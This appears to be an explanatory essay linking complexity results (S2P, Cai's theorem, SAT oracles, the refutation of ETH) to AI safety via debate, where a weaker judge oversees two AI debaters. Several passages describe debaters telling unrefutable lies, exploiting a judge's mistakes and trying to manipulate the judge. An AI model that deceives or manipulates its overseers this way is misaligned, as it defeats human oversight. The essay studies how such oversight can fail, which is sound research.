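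No circuit lower bound of n^k is known for NP for any k above 1. Chukhin and colleagues proved that at least one of two statements holds. The first is that NE, the class of languages whose "yes" answers have certificates checkable in time 2^(cn), contains a language that needs circuits of size 2^n/(2n). This would imply that NP has no circuits of any fixed polynomial size. The second is a version of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. The theorem does not settle the question for NP, because the second statement might be the only one that holds.

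## What the theorem says about an AI judge comparing two arguments

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a similar game, with two powerful provers and a weaker judge, as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. Two AI models see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

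Irving and colleagues measure how much a judge could learn from a debate by replacing the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm and giving the debaters unlimited computing power. This judge can decide the questions in P alone and those in NP by checking a single model's statement. If Alice makes a statement and Bob replies, the judge can decide any Σ2 question, because Alice wins exactly when some statement of hers holds up against every reply. Each further turn adds a quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, the judge can decide everything in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which contains the whole polynomial hierarchy.

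### Both arguments at once

S2P corresponds to a single-round debate in which both sides submit their arguments at the same time. Irving and colleagues suggest simultaneous moves as a way to remove any advantage from speaking first or second, but they give no complexity class for them, so treating such a debate as an S2P game is an inference. It holds only if, on every question, the side that is right has an irrefutable argument.

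Irving and colleagues warn that simultaneous moves may make the game harder to learn, because a model may have to randomise to play well. The S2P guarantee removes this need, since a model with an irrefutable argument can simply submit it.

"AI safety via debate" gives an example of a debate about where to go on vacation. If the judge can correctly rank any two destinations, one simultaneous round is enough, because the best destination is irrefutable. In the example, however, Alice proposes Alaska, Bob proposes Bali, and Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Alice's objection responds to Bob's proposal, so in a simultaneous round she would have to include an objection to every destination he might name.

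Recent debate theory also relies on debaters replying to each other. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) count how many bits the judge has to read. In one of their protocols, Alice writes down the value of every gate in a circuit and Bob points to a gate where she made a mistake. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates. Bob has to see Alice's list before he can point to a mistake, so if both sides submit at once, the judge has to find the disagreement instead, as in the proof that S2P contains P^NP.

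*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses another protocol with turns. Alice splits her claim into smaller claims and states which of them are true. Bob either shows that her conclusion depends too heavily on small errors in these claims, or picks one of them to debate further. Suppose Alice's claim is true only if most published papers in a field support it, and she says two thirds do. If her claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support do not support it, so Bob has at least a 1/4 chance of finding one of those if he picks at random from the papers she counts. Repeating the debate makes him very likely to catch her.

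In this protocol, an honest player wins whatever the other side does, with overwhelming probability if that player is Bob. According to Li and colleagues, the earlier protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) guaranteed only that Bob can beat each dishonest strategy of Alice's, using a strategy that may depend on hers. The difference resembles that between a matrix with an all-zeros column, which gives Bob a choice that works without knowing Alice's, and a matrix with only a zero in every row, where his choice may have to depend on hers.

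### What a judge with perfect search could do

By Cai's theorem, a judge with random coins and a SAT oracle can settle every S2P debate without hearing from either model. The judge can also find a collectively irrefutable set of arguments for the winning side. If each argument is 1,000 characters long, at eight bits per character, then n = 8,000 and the set has at most 8,001 members. A model that had this set and saw the opposing argument first could always choose a winning reply.

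No known method lets the judge find a single unbeatable argument, and Fortnow's theorem suggests that no such method exists, so a debater with the judge's oracle might not be able to find one either. This matters little when both sides submit at once, because the debater who is right can build a strong collectively irrefutable set and submit a random member, which almost always wins.

Debaters with less computing power face a harder problem, because one debater can efficiently produce a dishonest argument that the other cannot efficiently refute. Li and colleagues describe this *obfuscated arguments problem*. Cai's theorem doesn't help these debaters, because his algorithm uses the oracle at every step.

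The theorem also doesn't cover debates in which the debaters take turns. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, a judge with random bits and a SAT oracle can't decide every debate of one statement and one reply on its own, so it could still learn something from debaters who answer each other.

### What happens if the search misses an opponent

Cai's algorithm relies on the oracle being correct when it answers that no suitable string exists. An AI model that is merely good at searching cannot guarantee this, because a suitable string may exist even when the model finds none. If the model returns an unsuitable string, the algorithm can detect the error by running V.

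This can lead to a wrong answer in the changed game with eight opponents, where opponent 7 is irrefutable and the starting witness leaves 5, 7 and 8 as survivors. If the search finds 5 and 8 but misses 7, the algorithm outputs "yes" because witness 001 beats every survivor the search found. The correct answer is "no".

The other route to a "yes" fails in the same way. If an irrefutable opponent is the only survivor and the search misses it, the algorithm concludes that no opponent is left. The two "no" verdicts fail if the search misses a witness, though they don't depend on finding every opponent. So all four verdicts depend on a negative answer. False negatives in the sampling step matter less because they can only delay the verdict.

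Repeating the search helps if the failures are independent. A model that finds an existing string 99% of the time would then miss it ten times in a row with probability 10^−20. But a model may fail every time on some kinds of string, such as the only key that decrypts a message, and repeating the search doesn't help find those.

In a debate, the judge only compares the arguments that the models submit and never has to establish that no better argument exists. But the judge relies on the models to find the decisive arguments, so the wrong side can still win if a model misses one. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that a much stronger debater may be able to tell lies that the other can't refute, and they suggest using the same network for both debaters.

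### A judge that makes mistakes

Cai's algorithm needs the judge's complete program to write a SAT query about the judge. According to Li and colleagues, all earlier theoretical work on debate models human judgment as a black box, something we can question but not inspect. The algorithm can't translate a black box into a formula. Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the human's verdicts, mainly to save human time. If the model's parameters are fixed and it uses no randomness, it is a program that the algorithm can write queries about. However, those queries are about the model's verdicts, including its mistakes.

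Even very rare mistakes can break the S2P guarantee. Suppose n = 100 and a witness y should beat every opponent, but the judge wrongly rules against y with probability 2^−50, or about one in 10^15, independently for each opponent. Since there are 2^100 opponents, about 2^50 of them beat y by mistake. Testing the judge on random opponents would almost never reveal a mistake, but a search with the SAT oracle finds such an opponent in 101 queries.

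Once y is no longer an irrefutable witness, the proof doesn't guarantee that the algorithm's answer is right. If the judge's mistakes also give the wrong side an irrefutable argument, the algorithm will never output the right answer. It still correctly decides the game that V defines, but that game no longer matches the question we wanted to answer.

In Irving and colleagues' experiment, debaters exploited a judge's weak points. The judge was a network trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. The debaters, who saw the whole image, each committed to a digit, one true and one false, and took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They chose each pixel by a search that tested 10,000 continuations on the judge itself.

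With random pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time, while the honest side won 88.9% of the debates. The successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. For example, it was particularly easy to convince the judge that a 5 was an 8. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because the debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels. An honest debater couldn't show that the image was black where an 8 would be white.

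More advanced judges make mistakes too. In one comparison in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, although the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.068). Stronger models have come out since, but higher average accuracy would not restore the guarantee if a search could still find the remaining mistakes.

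Irving and colleagues also consider a debater that tries to manipulate the judge instead of arguing honestly. They propose that the other debater can win by pointing out the attempt. This defence is unavailable in a simultaneous round, because neither debater sees the other's argument in time to respond.

### What an NP oracle would cost

The algorithm makes only polynomially many queries, but each is a satisfiability problem that a real computer would have to solve. Until October 2026, a standard assumption about the running time was the *exponential-time hypothesis* (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which the formula is an "and" of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". ETH states that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes time 2^(cN) on formulas with N variables.

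ETH is false. OpenAI announced a proof on October 26, 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, together with a version for the proof checker Lean. Anthropic released its own proof soon afterwards. Other researchers have since found simpler proofs, including one reported a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026).

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. For clauses of any fixed length, it decides satisfiability, and even counts the satisfying assignments, in time

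2^(O(N · log log N / √(log N)))

times a polynomial in the size of the formula. The O hides a constant factor. The exponent grows more slowly than N, so the algorithm eventually beats 2^(cN) for every c > 0. This also refutes the strong exponential-time hypothesis, a stricter assumption which implies ETH.

The improvement grows very slowly with N. If we ignore the constant, the exponent equals N at N = 65,536 and falls to N/2 only at N = 2^256, or about 10^77 variables. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated from the algorithm's parameters that it searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so no computer could store an input large enough to benefit.

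Even without this obstacle, the algorithm would probably not make the queries in Cai's loop faster. When we translate the judge's program into a 3-SAT formula, each gate adds a variable. With n = 1,024, a judge with a million gates, and a sample of 2,048 opponents, the formula has about two billion variables. Again ignoring the constant, OpenAI's bound has an exponent of about 1.8 billion, while trying every witness takes only 2^1024 runs of the judge on the sample. Computational Complexity says the algorithm brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem for the same reason. The translation to 3-SAT adds too many variables to improve on the best algorithms, which still take roughly 2^n time for n cities.

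The refutation removes one reason to believe that an NP oracle must take a lot of computation to implement, but it doesn't show that an efficient implementation exists. P = NP would require a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT. Even subexponential algorithms for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in time 2^(N^o(1)), where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of N, such as N^0.01. OpenAI's bound is far from this subexponential bound.

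Whether P equals NP was still open in early December 2026. Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he believes the two classes differ and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. He adds that the answer might not settle how hard these problems are in practice, since P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the classes could differ while SAT solvers work well on the formulas people care about. He predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever outperform conflict-driven clause learning, the standard method in practical solvers. These solvers can also prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, which Cai's algorithm needs, but they take exponential time on some formulas.

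If P = NP and some algorithm for NP problems is fast enough to use, a judge could do more than Cai's theorem guarantees. The whole polynomial hierarchy would equal P, so the judge could answer exists-forall questions, build an unbeatable argument bit by bit, and settle debates with any fixed number of turns without help from debaters. Debaters might still be useful when the number of turns grows with the length of the question, because nobody knows whether P = NP would imply P = PSPACE.
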